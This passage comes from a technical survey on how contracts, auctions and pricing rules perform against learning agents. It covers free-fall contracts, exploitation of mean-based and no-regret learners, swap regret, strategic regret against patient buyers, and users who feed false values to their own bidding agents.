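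An agent can easily satisfy the definition if it sees the payoffs of all actions. If it sees only the payoff of the action it chose, it has to keep trying actions that look bad, which conflicts with the requirement to avoid them. In *Mean-based algorithms*, Durmann and Kleber (2026) proved that in this case the tolerance after t rounds cannot shrink faster than 1/√t. They also constructed a mean-based generalisation of the ε-greedy recipe, so the class includes more than the algorithms that auction theorists favour. The bound means that a designer can predict such an agent reliably only over a long interaction. The gains below also hold for large T, and a relationship of a few dozen rounds may be too short for them.

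### A contract that pays first and then stops

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a designer who hires the same agent round after round. In its main example, a project either succeeds, which is worth 1 to the designer, or fails. The designer sees the outcome but not the agent's effort.

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
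| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

The designer pays the agent a share of each success. At a share of 1/3, medium effort just covers its cost, so the agent is indifferent between medium effort and none. At 2/3, medium and high effort both net the agent 1/6. Paying very slightly more than either share makes the agent choose the higher effort level. The designer keeps 2/3 of a success half the time with medium effort, and 1/3 of a success every time with high effort. Both average 1/3 per round, so the best fixed contract earns T/3 over T rounds.

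The free-fall contract pays slightly over 2/3 for the first T/2 rounds and nothing for the rest. A mean-based agent decides by comparing these totals, which leave out the slight excess over 2/3:

| Total payoff from always choosing | After T/2 rounds | After 3T/4 rounds | After T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium effort | T/12 | T/24 | 0 |
| High effort | T/12 | −T/24 | −T/6 |

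In the first half, the slight excess puts high effort ahead, so the agent works hard. After the switch, each round takes 1/2 off the total for high effort but only 1/6 off the total for medium effort. High effort falls behind almost at once, but medium effort still looks better than none until the last round, because its gains from the first half outweigh its losses since the switch. The agent therefore works at medium effort for T/2 rounds without pay.

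The designer earns 1/3 per round in the first half and 1/2 per round in the second:

T/2 × 1/3 + T/2 × 1/2 = T/6 + T/4 = 5T/12

This is 25% more than the best fixed contract. The agent earns T/12 in the first half and loses it all in the second.

Guruganesh and colleagues do not calculate what happens if the agent stops working at the switch. In that case, the designer earns only the T/6 from the first half, which is half of what the best fixed contract would have earned. Per round, D is 5/12 − 1/6 = 1/4. A designer unsure which kind of agent it faces should choose the free-fall contract only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the agent is mean-based.

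The agent needs no foresight to stop in time. Its actions don't change the later terms, so its best strategy is to respond optimally to the current contract in each round. A myopic agent that reads the current contract can do this as well as a patient one. The designer gains only because a mean-based agent gives weight to old rounds.

### Why the designer should stop paying all at once

Guruganesh and colleagues proved that whenever the outcome is either success or failure, no sequence of contracts guarantees the designer more against all mean-based agents than the best free-fall contract. The same holds with more outcomes if the designer only ever pays a share of its reward.

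The proof relies on a mean-based agent in effect responding to the average of all contracts so far. In the example, the average share is 2/3 up to round T/2, then falls as the unpaid rounds accumulate, and reaches 1/3 at T. A designer who pays a little along the way to slow this fall could instead pay the same money earlier, while the agent is still choosing a higher effort, and nothing later. The average would end up in the same place, but the agent would spend more rounds at the higher effort. By repeating this argument, Guruganesh and colleagues turn any sequence of contracts into a free-fall contract that is at least as good. The best free-fall contract starts and ends at averages that leave the agent indifferent between two neighbouring efforts, so a program can find it by trying every pair of such points.

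The result extends to more complicated contracts as long as the designer only scales the whole contract up or down. It fails if the designer can change the pay for each outcome separately. Guruganesh and colleagues found a counterexample by computer search, with four actions and four outcomes, in which the best free-fall contract earns at most 0.753 per round and another sequence earns at least 0.764.

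### Cases where the agent gains too

In the example, whether the free-fall contract hurts the agent depends on which fixed contract it replaces. The agent would have earned T/6 under the 2/3 contract and nothing under the 1/3 contract. The designer is indifferent between the two, but if high effort costs the agent very slightly more than 1/2, the 1/3 contract becomes the designer's only best choice. The free-fall contract then raises total welfare by about a quarter and leaves the agent no worse off than under the 1/3 contract.

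Guruganesh and colleagues also constructed problems where both sides gain a lot. The agent has n levels of effort, and the value of the output doubles from each level to the next. Costs are set so that the designer earns about the same at every level if it pays just enough to induce that level, while the agent earns more at higher levels. If the designer must keep the contract fixed, a tiny extra profit at a low level is enough to make it choose that level. If it can stop paying later, it prefers to start at the highest level, where output is large, and collect that output for free as the agent's effort falls. It also earns most by ending the fall while the average contract is still fairly generous. Compared with the fixed contract, total welfare is higher by a factor proportional to n, and the agent's own payoff by a factor proportional to log n.

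These cases persist under small changes to the payoffs, so they are not coincidences. They also suggest that learner dependence is not always bad for the agents. If an agent stopped working at the switch, the designer would learn to offer the poor fixed contract instead.

### When the end date is uncertain

The designer in these examples knows the number of rounds, T. Suppose that in the three-effort example it plans a free-fall contract for T rounds, but the relationship ends earlier or later. If it ends at T/2, the designer has earned T/6, no more than under a fixed contract. If it runs past T, the agent stops working and the designer's total stays at 5T/12, which a fixed contract would reach at 5T/4. The free-fall contract is ahead only if the relationship ends between T/2 and 5T/4.

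The designer could resume paying slightly over 1/3 at round T, which would keep the agent at medium effort. The designer would keep its lead of T/12 over the fixed contract, but the lead would shrink as a share of the growing total. To make the lead grow in proportion to the total, the designer would have to keep lowering the average contract, which it cannot do forever.

Guruganesh and colleagues generalised this. Suppose the designer knows only that the end will come between some earliest date and γ̄ times that date. For any percentage advantage over the best fixed contract, there is a γ̄ beyond which no sequence of contracts, even a randomised one, can guarantee that advantage at every possible end date. If the designer has an advantage when the end date is known, some of it survives for every finite γ̄, but it may be tiny. Agents do not need to know the end date to learn without regret,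 so keeping it uncertain protects a mean-based agent without changing how it learns.

### Selling to a buyer who learns

Braverman and colleagues found an even larger effect in sales. A seller offers one item per round to the same buyer, whose value for it changes at random. In their running example, the value is 1/4 half of the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, which averages to 1/2. A fixed price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1 earns the seller 1/4 per round on average, and no other fixed price earns more.

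Now the seller lets the buyer bid either 0 or 1. A bid of 0 wins nothing and costs nothing. A bid of 1 always wins the item, which is free for the first T/2 rounds and costs 1 afterwards. The buyer keeps separate totals for each of its possible values:

- With a value of 1, it never loses by bidding 1 and does so throughout.
- With a value of 1/2, it gains 1/2 per round in the first half and loses 1/2 per round in the second. Its total reaches zero only at round T, so it also bids 1 throughout.
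- With a value of 1/4, it gains 1/4 per round in the first half and then loses 3/4 per round. Its total reaches zero at 2T/3, and it switches to bidding 0.

The seller earns 1 in every round between T/2 and 2T/3, for a total of T/6. After that, the buyer buys half of the time, which earns the seller another T/6. The combined T/3 is more than the T/4 from a fixed price. Braverman and colleagues could push the revenue arbitrarily close to the buyer's full value, here T/2, by adding more bids, each with its own generous and expensive stretches. The same auction works for any distribution of values, so the seller does not need to know the distribution.

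This auction relies on a buyer bidding 1 when the item is worth only 1/4 to it. Bidding above one's value never helps in ordinary auctions, so a buyer might reasonably refuse to do it. Braverman and colleagues showed that the seller can still gain something from a buyer that refuses, by running a first-price auction with a minimum bid that falls over time. In the example, a bid of 1/2 always wins, and a bid of 1/4 wins only after round T/3. A buyer with a value of 1 could switch to the lower bid at that point, but the higher bid's total payoff stays ahead until round T. The seller earns 7T/24.

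The two auctions differ greatly in how much they depend on the buyer's memory. The table's middle column is calculated from these examples and is not a result in the papers. The calculation assumes that the agent responds to each round's terms and breaks ties in the designer's favour.

| Designer's total payoff | Mean-based agent | Agent that responds to current terms | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
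| Free-fall contract | 5T/12 | T/6 | T/3 |
| Free item, then a price of 1 | T/3 | T/8 | T/4 |
| Falling minimum bid | 7T/24 | T/4 | T/4 |

With the falling minimum bid, the seller loses only the extra gain if the buyer is more alert. Each of the minimum bids would have been an optimal fixed price, so the seller does no worse than with a fixed rule. With the other two mechanisms, the designer gives up income in one half of the interaction to earn it back in the other, and loses half of the benchmark if the agent does not respond as intended. A designer seeking this kind of gain could therefore limit the risk by varying the terms only among rules that would each do well on their own.

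### Several buyers

With several buyers, the seller can collect the full value only if it finds the buyer who values the item most and gives it to them. Cai and colleagues solved this with an auction that runs in phases. In the first half of a phase, the seller runs an ordinary second-price auction in which each bid stands for a value. Truthful bidding is dominant there, so the bid that matches a buyer's value builds up the highest total payoff. In the second half, the winner also pays a surcharge of twice the gap between the two highest values. Suppose a buyer with a value of 0.8 beats one with 0.5. It gains 0.3 from each such win in the first half. In the second half it pays 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and loses 0.3, which cancels the gain.

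By the end of the phase, the next-lower bid has become equally attractive. The seller then shifts the meaning of the bids down by one and starts again. Except in a few early phases that set up the buyers' totals, the item goes to the highest-value buyer and the buyers make almost no profit. The seller's revenue comes arbitrarily close to the expected highest value. No seller can get more from no-regret buyers, because they could always have bid zero.

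Cai and colleagues call their auction fairly impractical, and bidders seem unlikely to accept surcharges that push the price above what they are willing to pay. The theorem is more useful as a warning about how much a seller could in principle take from bidders who use common learning algorithms. A study cited by Braverman and colleagues offers some evidence that real bidders resemble no-regret learners. It found that advertisers' bids on Microsoft's search engine Bing were largely consistent with this kind of learning. But the study did not identify which algorithms the advertisers used, and some no-regret algorithms protect bidders from this kind of seller.

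### Learners that hold the designer to a fixed rule

A mean-based agent under the free-fall contract has no regret in the usual sense, because it ends with zero and neither constant medium effort nor constant idleness would have earned more. But if it had idled in every round where it had chosen medium effort, it would have saved 1/6 in each of T/2 rounds, or T/12 in total.

The gain from the best such replacement is the agent's *swap regret*. Formally, a replacement is a function π that assigns to each action another action or the same one, and swap regret is

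max over π of Σₜ [ u(π(bₜ), t) − u(bₜ, t) ]

where bₜ is the action the agent chose in round t and u(b, t) is what action b would have earned in that round. Ordinary regret allows only functions that send every action to the same one. A no-swap-regret learner keeps this sum small relative to T.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a designer facing a learner with no swap regret can earn essentially no more than by committing to the best fixed rule. Let V, the *Stackelberg value*, be the most the designer can earn per round by committing to one rule, possibly a randomised one, to which the agent plays a best response. The proof groups the rounds by the agent's action. Take all the rounds in which the agent chose b, and average the designer's play over them. If another action did clearly better than b against this average, the agent could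 have gained by swapping b for it, so b must be close to a best response. The designer could have committed to this average from the start, so it earned at most about V per round in those rounds. The same applies to every other action, so the designer's total over T rounds is at most VT plus a term that becomes negligible relative to T as T grows.

Under the free-fall contract, the agent exerts medium effort in exactly the unpaid rounds. The average contract over those rounds is zero, and medium effort is not a best response to it. A no-swap-regret agent would have to stop exerting medium effort soon after the switch to zero pay, which would leave the designer with about T/6.

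Deng and colleagues also showed that a designer can secure almost V per round against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the agent's actions is redundant. The designer commits to a rule that makes the desired action slightly better for the agent than the others. For a single agent, a fixed rule of this kind therefore has a D of nearly zero over all no-regret learners, including mean-based ones. A designer loses this guarantee if it tries to get more than V.

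Deng and colleagues proved that ordinary no-regret learning prevents the designer from gaining substantially in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and in games where the agent has only two actions. The lever game has two actions, and the designer gained nothing there. It paid 1.1 for 1,000 rounds and nothing for 100, an average of exactly 1 per pull, which is the lowest fixed payment that covers A's cost. With three actions, the designer can gain substantially even without payments. In one game that Deng and colleagues constructed, the best commitment earns the designer 0 per round, while playing one action for the first half and another for the second earns almost 1 per round against a mean-based learner.

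Braverman and colleagues' auction needs only two bids because the buyer has several possible values and learns separately for each. With a value of 1/2, the buyer would have done better to stop bidding at 2T/3, as it did with a value of 1/4. The researchers designed a learning algorithm that avoids this kind of regret. Against a buyer that uses it, the seller cannot earn noticeably more than it would by charging the best fixed price.

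A learner needs low swap regret to be protected in every game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any algorithm without it, there is a game in which a designer earns substantially more than V per round. However, in problems where both sides gain from free fall, a no-swap-regret agent gets the fixed contract and ends up poorer than it would under free fall.

### Recent results on exploitation and resistance

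*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) presents an easier way to protect bidders in auctions, which works with any no-regret algorithm, including multiplicative weights, and changes only what the bidder feeds into it. The bidder describes its whole strategy by the share of its values, from lowest to highest, at which it makes each bid, instead of learning a separate bid for each value. It then updates these shares according to how a small change in each would have affected its payoff. If all bidders do this, the seller's average revenue can exceed that of the best truthful auction only by an amount that shrinks to zero over time. This holds even if the seller changes the auction every round, provided that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. The auctions of Braverman and colleagues meet both conditions.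 Two bidders with the same algorithm and the same values can thus bring the seller very different revenues depending on what they feed into the algorithm, so naming the algorithm is not enough to describe the learners in C.

Exploiting a mean-based agent can also be hard in practice. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* gives an efficient method for one family of contracts, but according to *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025), finding the best long-run strategy is NP-hard in general games, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. A designer who does not know the agent's payoffs would want to test a rule and observe the agent's best response, but a mean-based agent responds to the whole history, so undoing the effect of earlier trials can take exponentially long.

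When one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent can still make small gains against a learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, found two sources of these gains for a broad family of learners that includes multiplicative weights. With a small step size, the learner is slow to drop bad actions, and an opponent that plays a fixed strategy earns an amount proportional to 1 divided by the step size. With a large step size, the learner reacts strongly to each round, and an opponent that alternates between two strategies can earn an amount proportional to the step size times T, the number of rounds. The learner does best with a step size of about 1/√T, which balances the two but still leaves the opponent a total gain of order √T. For T = 10,000, this is on the order of 100, or 0.01 per round.

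Noisy feedback does not by itself make a learner safe. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), by the same two researchers, studies a learner that sees its payoffs only with random errors and shrinks its step size over time. Under fairly general conditions, an opponent that plays a fixed strategy against this learner earns no more than a constant, however long the game lasts. But an opponent that knows the update rule can still profit by alternating, without observing the errors.

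### A tax schedule that scored well before work fell

In the contracts and auctions above, the designer plans the switch, but a similar gain can appear unplanned during co-training. In the tax run of Yang and colleagues, for example, welfare peaked early, near episode 1,300, and fell to its low near episode 8,900.

The welfare score is productivity times equality, and taxes affect the two at different speeds. Each episode has ten tax periods, and at the end of each the planner divides the tax revenue evenly among the agents. A higher tax therefore raises equality within the same episode, before the agents learn to work less. Suppose equality starts at 0.5 on an index that falls in proportion to the gaps between incomes. A flat tax of 80% cuts every gap by 80% and immediately raises equality to 0.9. The score rises by 80% and stays above its old level until productivity has fallen by more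 than 44%.

Yang and colleagues tested the agents and the tax schedule over 100 episodes at each of three points in the training run. Welfare was higher at episode 1,300 than at episode 100,000, even though the agents earned less before redistribution. Yang and colleagues describe the early score as artificially inflated.

Productivity then recovered between episodes 25,000 and 100,000, while equality stayed roughly constant. By then the tax schedule resembled the progressive US federal schedule, but with much lower rates on incomes between 39 and 84 coins, where most skilled agents below the very top fell.

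The agents in this economy were not mean-based. They learned by a policy-gradient method that limits how far a policy can move in one update, which also makes them slow to abandon a habit. Their initial tax-free phase corresponded to the paid half of a free-fall contract. In other runs, where the agents learned from scratch under taxes, welfare rose over the first 50,000 episodes while equality fell, the reverse of the pattern behind the early peak. This is consistent with the peak having relied on old working habits. But the detailed measurements come from a single run, and the tax rates kept changing between the peak and the low. To find out how much of the collapse the schedule of episode 1,300 caused, Yang and colleagues would have had to freeze it and keep training the agents.

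## Rules that work only on short-sighted agents

Unlike a free-fall contract, many mechanisms change their terms in response to the agent's actions. For example, a shop may raise a price after a customer accepts it, or a regulator may tighten a target after a firm meets it. This gives patient agents a reason to appear less willing or less able than they are, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. Such a mechanism can do very well with myopic agents but earn nothing from patient ones.

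### A seller that searches for the buyer's value

Suppose a seller offers the same buyer one item in each of 100 rounds. Each item is worth 0.8 to the buyer, but the seller knows only that the value lies between 0 and 1. To narrow this range, the seller sets the price in each of the first three rounds at the midpoint of the range that the buyer's answers have left open, starting at 0.5. In the remaining 97 rounds, it charges the highest price the buyer accepted in those three rounds, or zero if the buyer accepted none.

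| Round | Offer to a myopic buyer | Answer | Offer to a patient buyer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | accepts | 0.5 | rejects |
| 2 | 0.75 | accepts | 0.25 | rejects |
| 3 | 0.875 | rejects | 0.125 | rejects |
| 4 to 100 | 0.75 | accepts | 0 | accepts |

The myopic buyer pays 0.5 once and 0.75 in 98 rounds, so the seller earns 74.0. The buyer's surplus, its value minus the price summed over all purchases, is 0.3 + 98 × 0.05 = 5.2. The patient buyer turns down three offers below its value and then gets the item free 97 times. Its surplus is 97 × 0.8 = 77.6, and the seller earns nothing. If C contains such a buyer, this rule has a D of 74, all of the seller's revenue in training.

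The buyer doesn't need to be very patient to do this. Rejecting all three offers is its best strategy if its discount factor is above about 0.84. Even with a discount factor just above 0.23, it does better to accept 0.5, reject 0.75 and accept 0.625, which cuts the seller's revenue to 61.75. The seller can count on 74.0 only from a buyer that hardly looks ahead.

### Regret measured against an honest buyer

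Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) pointed out in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* that a no-regret pricing algorithm does not solve this problem. Ordinary regret compares the seller's revenue with that of the best fixed price, given how the buyer actually responded. If the buyer rejects every price above some tiny amount, that amount is the best price in hindsight, and the algorithm learns to charge it. The seller then earns almost nothing despite having no regret. This happens sooner when the algorithm is better at minimising regret.

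Amin and colleagues therefore defined *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's revenue with what it would have earned from an honest buyer at the best fixed price. For a buyer with a constant value v, this is

Regret = Tv − revenue from a buyer that plays its best strategy

where T is the number of rounds. The seller announces its algorithm in advance, and the buyer chooses the strategy that maximises its discounted surplus. With no discounting, the bisecting seller's regret is 80, the full value of the 100 items.

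The buyer gives round t a weight γₜ, which never rises over time. Its total discount weight is

T_γ = γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_T

This equals T for a buyer that does not discount at all. For a constant discount factor of 0.9, it approaches 10 and never exceeds it. Amin and colleagues proved that for every pricing algorithm there is a buyer against which

Regret ≥ T_γ / 12

The proof turns the repeated sale into a single one. Suppose the seller asks the buyer for its value, works out how a buyer with that value would play all T rounds, and draws one of those rounds at random, with probability γₜ/T_γ for round t. The buyer gets the result of that round, which is either the item at that round's price or nothing. The buyer's expected surplus is its discounted surplus from the repeated sale divided by T_γ. Because the seller works out the best play for whatever value the buyer reports, the buyer cannot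 gain by lying about its value.

But no truthful single sale can collect the full value from every possible buyer. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average value is 1/2, but a truthful sale can earn at most 1/4 on average. The seller must therefore fall short by at least 1/4 for some value. (Amin and colleagues use a looser bound, which is why they get 1/12.) Multiplying this shortfall by T_γ gives the discounted shortfall in the repeated sale, and the seller's actual, undiscounted shortfall is at least as large.

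If the buyer does not discount, the seller loses an average of at least 1/12 per round, however long the interaction lasts. No-regret pricing is then impossible, as it is whenever T_γ grows in proportion to T. Amin and colleagues note that the seller could still learn the buyer's value, for example by drawing every price at random, since the buyer would then have no reason to lie. But the seller cannot profit from that knowledge, because the buyer would start to lie once prices depended on its answers. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the theorem only guarantees a total loss of about 0.8, which is negligible when averaged over many rounds.

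### Making lies expensive

Several pricing rules come close to this limit by making it costly for the buyer to mislead the seller. Monotone, the simplest rule Amin and colleagues propose, starts at a price of 1 and lowers it by a small percentage after each rejection. It never raises the price, so accepting honestly does not harm the buyer. For 100 rounds, the recommended cut is about 9%, and a buyer that rejects a good offer to get that cut gives up a whole round's surplus.

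The following table compares this rule with the bisecting offers and a fixed price, calculated for a buyer with a value of 0.8.

| Seller's revenue over 100 rounds | Myopic buyer | Discount factor of 0.9 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisecting offers | 74.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monotone | 72.9 | 38.6 | 7.7 |
| Fixed price of 0.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The monotone rule earns almost as much as bisection from the myopic buyer, and its revenue falls more gradually as the buyer becomes more patient. The fixed price has a D of zero, but it would earn nothing from a buyer whose value is below 0.5.

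Another way to discourage lying is to repeat a rejected price several times before lowering it. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) credits this idea to Mohri and colleagues. Suppose the buyer with a value of 0.8 faces a price of 0.5. Accepting once earns it 0.3. If it rejects the price r times, the best it can get is a free item in every later round, which is worth 0.8γʳ/(1 − γ) at a discount factor of γ. To make the payoff from rejecting less than 0.3, the seller has to offer the price 3 times when γ = 0.5, 32 times when γ = 0.9, and 556 times when γ = 0.99.

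A pricing algorithm is *consistent* if, like bisection, it never goes below a price the buyer has accepted or above one the buyer has rejected. Drutsa reports that when the seller doesn't know the number of rounds, T, every consistent algorithm has worst-case regret proportional to T, even if it repeats rejected prices. PRRFES avoids this. It never goes below an accepted price, but it sometimes returns to a rejected price and then goes higher. Treating acceptances and rejections differently makes sense because the buyer has a reason to fake a rejection but not an acceptance.

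*The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) compares these rules and adds a better one. The table shows how their regret grows, omitting constant factors. The last column applies when the buyer's discount factor stays fixed as T grows.

| Pricing rule | Regret in general | Regret with a constant discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | T_γ √T | √T |
| PRRFES | T_γ log T_γ log log T | log log T |
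| A 2022 algorithm by Haghtalab and colleagues | log T + T_γ log T_γ | log T |
| Two-item menus | T_γ | constant |

With a single price per round, no rule can improve on log log T, even against a myopic buyer. log log T grows very slowly and, with logarithms to base 2, is still below 5 for a million rounds.

Menus do better than a single price because the seller can also offer part of the item, or a lower tier of service. If the price of a share a is a²/2, a myopic buyer with a value of 0.8 buys 0.8 of the item, which reveals its value in one round. A patient buyer would lie, so Zuo's rule narrows the range of possible values in phases. In each phase, the buyer chooses between the whole item and a smaller share at a lower price, and its choice shows roughly which half of the remaining range contains its value. If the buyer changes its choice during a phase, the seller permanently stops selling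 to it. The phases are long enough that a false choice costs the buyer more than it could gain later. As the range narrows, the smaller share approaches the whole item, so the seller loses little when the buyer picks it, whereas it loses the entire sale when a buyer rejects a single price.

These guarantees hold only for buyers that are no more patient than the seller assumes. Zuo's rule requires the discount factor as an input. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019) extends PRRFES to several bidders by dealing with one at a time and quoting the others a minimum price of 1/(1 − γ₀), which is prohibitive only for bidders with discount factors up to γ₀. A designer who tests such a rule on buyers with a discount factor of 0.9 learns little about how it will perform at 0.99.

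How patient real buyers are depends on who counts as the buyer. Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are impatient, because an advert loses most of its value soon after a user has looked at the product or once a film has opened. But *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) reports that most companies that want to display adverts bid through intermediaries, which deal with the same seller billions of times a day. An intermediary may plan for years, even if each advert loses its value within days, so it can bid below its true values for a while if this lowers the minimum prices that the seller later derives from its bids.

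### The No Learning Theorem

Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, state a long-known result that they call the No Learning Theorem. It applies to a seller facing one buyer whose private value stays the same throughout. The seller knows the distribution of values and commits to a pricing policy in advance. The buyer plans ahead, and both sides discount the future equally. Under these assumptions, no policy that adapts to the buyer's answers earns more on average than charging the best fixed price in every round.

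The proof again simulates the buyer's play and picks a round at random, this time with equal probabilities. The resulting single sale is truthful and earns the policy's average revenue per round. No truthful single sale can earn more than selling at the best fixed price.

This gives a simple check for learner dependence. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the best fixed price is 0.5, which earns 25 on average over 100 rounds. The bisecting seller earns about 43 on average from myopic buyers. No rule can earn more than 25 from buyers that do not discount, so at least 18 of the 43 depends on the buyers' short-sightedness. In fact, all 43 does, because buyers that do not discount would reject all three offers whatever their value.

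The assumption of equal discounting is essential. *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (2018) shows that a seller can beat the best fixed price whenever the buyer and seller discount differently, even if the buyer is more patient. A more patient buyer will pay more now for good terms later than those terms cost the seller.

Albert and colleagues' own results concern the wider class of *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds. Examples include pricing, setting road tolls and deciding which targets to guard against an attacker. They find that a leader can usually profit from what it learns, even if the follower is fully patient, but that pricing is an exception.

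A small change to the pricing problem lets a seller gain by adapting, even when the buyer plans ahead. If the buyer's value is 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability, a fixed price of 96 earns 32 per round on average, and adapting cannot improve on it. But if the seller may only charge 22, 40 or 61, its best fixed policy is a lottery between 22 and 61 with an average price of 35, where the buyer decides before the draw. This earns 23.3 per round. Over two rounds, the seller can earn 26.2 per round by charging 61 first and switching to the lottery only if the buyer refuses. A buyer with a value of 96 has no reason to pretend its value is lower, because it gains 70 in total by accepting 61 twice, but only 61 on average by refusing once and then playing the lottery.

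Albert and colleagues also give a general condition under which the leader gains from learning. Under the best fixed policy, some group of follower types must respond in ways that no type outside the group does, and the leader's best policy for that group alone must differ from the fixed policy. The leader can then keep to the fixed policy until the last round and use what it has learned only there. Imitating another group would lower a follower's payoff in every earlier round and could raise it only in the last, so followers have no reason to lie if the game is long enough. Delaying the use of feedback is also a remedy in other settings. Pricing does not meet the condition, because at the best fixed price there is always a type that is indifferent between buying and refusing.

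In games with random payoffs, the probability that the condition fails falls in inverse proportion to the number of follower types. With five actions on each side, the condition held in 40 of 100 random games with two types and in 71 of 100 with five types. These figures support the claim that pricing is unusual, but real incentive problems are not random games, and in many of them, as in pricing, one side wants to pay less and the other wants to be paid more. A gain confined to the last round may also be small. A rule that adapts to patient agents has to limit what they can gain by lying, which is possible in some problems and not in others.

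### Sellers that cannot commit, and mixed populations

The results so far assume that the seller sticks to its announced rule. Many sellers would rather change their prices whenever this looks profitable. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) studies such a seller when some buyers are myopic, others plan ahead, and the seller cannot tell them apart.

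Patel and colleagues first solved a two-round version in which all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. If fewer than about 63% of buyers plan ahead, the seller does best to target the myopic ones and earns a high revenue. Above that share, it targets the forward-looking buyers and earns less. Surprisingly, adding a few myopic buyers to an entirely forward-looking population reduces revenue further. The seller then has more reason to believe that a buyer who refuses an offer values the item little, so forward-looking buyers can pretend more successfully that they do. Patel and colleagues proved that this drop in revenue occurs for a wide range of value distributions.

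A designer who tested such a pricing policy once with only myopic buyers and once with only patient ones would miss the worst case, which occurs with a mix of the two. For adaptive mechanisms, C should therefore include mixed populations.

The results differ when the interaction has no set end. Earlier work had found an equilibrium in which the seller learns nothing from patient buyers and, if values can be as low as zero, gives the item away every day. Patel and colleagues showed that this equilibrium disappears once there are any myopic buyers. They also found equilibria in which the seller does learn and earns a substantial share of what it could with commitment, even if myopic buyers are extremely rare. But similar equilibria exist with no myopic buyers, so a seller cannot tell from theory alone which outcome to expect.

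### When patience helps the designer

In pricing, the two sides' interests conflict over every payment, but in other problems they partly agree, and the designer may then do better with a patient agent than with a myopic one. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, studied an agent that observes the state of the world and reports it to a designer, who then chooses an action. They generated random environments without payments and varied how closely the agent's interests matched the designer's, from −1 (directly opposed) to 1 (identical). For each environment, they computed the designer's best mechanism for a patient agent and for a myopic one.

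When interests were directly opposed, the designer did better with the myopic agent. The difference disappeared at an alignment of about −0.25, where interests were still slightly opposed, and above that the designer did better with the patient agent. With identical interests, a patient agent was as good for the designer as an honest one. A myopic agent was slightly worse, because it sometimes misreported for a small immediate benefit at the expense of a larger one later. A designer can also reward or punish a patient agent in later rounds for what it reports now, which has no effect on a myopic agent.

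The differences between the two types of agent were small, and each point in the results is an average of only ten random environments. Ignoring incentives made a much larger difference. In the simplest environments, with two states and two actions, a mechanism designed for honest agents achieved about 75% of the honest benchmark when interests were opposed and 85% when they were unrelated. The mechanisms designed for strategic agents achieved about 95%. In the most complex environments with opposed interests, the mechanism for honest agents fell below 20%, while those for strategic agents still reached about 70%.

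Zhang and Conitzer gave each type of agent a mechanism designed for it. They did not run the mechanism for myopic agents on patient ones, so the experiment does not measure D. Their results on computing time suggest why designers may assume myopia. The time needed to find the best mechanism for a myopic agent grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For a patient agent over a long horizon, even guaranteeing slightly more than 7/8 of the best possible result is NP-hard.

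### Myopic agents with forward-looking users

A designer might try to ensure that agents are myopic by providing the agents itself. Advertising platforms often do something like this, with software that bids on an advertiser's behalf once the advertiser enters its value for a click or a sale. But the advertiser can still look ahead when it chooses what value to enter, even if the software does not.

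A user can gain against the bisecting seller by entering a false value into a myopic agent that accepts any price up to that value. If the user's true value is 0.8 and they enter it, their surplus is 5.2. If they enter 0.1 instead, the agent rejects 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, then accepts the free item 97 times, and the user's surplus is 77.6. This agent would pass unit tests for hidden incentives, which check whether a learner gives up reward now to change what it will face later. To cover this case, C has to include agents whose users have given them false information.

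*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses this problem for no-regret agents that play against each other. In one example, two firms make the same product at a cost of 1/2 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity. Each firm tells its agent the cost and lets the agent choose how much to produce. If both firms enter the true cost, each agent produces 1/6 on average, and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm enters 3/8 instead, its agent produces more than it would at the true cost, and the rival's agent responds by producing less. The first firm's profit rises to 1/32, and the rival's falls to 1/64.

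The rival can do the same. In the equilibrium between the users, both enter 2/5 and each earns 1/50, less than if both had been honest. Buyers benefit because the firms produce more and the price falls. In a variant of matching pennies, one player raises its average payoff from 1/5 to 1/3 by understating one of its payoffs. But when both players choose their false entries optimally, they earn the same as if both had been honest. Misinforming one's agent can help or hurt the other users.

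Even a dominant strategy does not guarantee that users will enter true values into their agents. A user may still gain if its agent plays a different strategy, because the other agents learn to respond to it. Kolumbus and Nisan report that with common no-regret agents, users of a second-price auction have an incentive to enter false values, while users of a first-price auction do best to enter true ones. This is the reverse of the standard result for people who bid directly.

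These results describe long-run averages, and a user needs to know a lot about the other agents to find the best false entry. Someone who buys repeatedly from the bisecting seller only needs to notice that a lower entry leads to lower prices.

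## Rules tuned to an exploration schedule

Even when agents never look ahead, how often they try actions that look inferior can also change what a mechanism achieves. Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning agents that pick a random action with probability ε and otherwise pick the action with the highest estimated value. After each round, such an agent updates only its estimate for the action it took.

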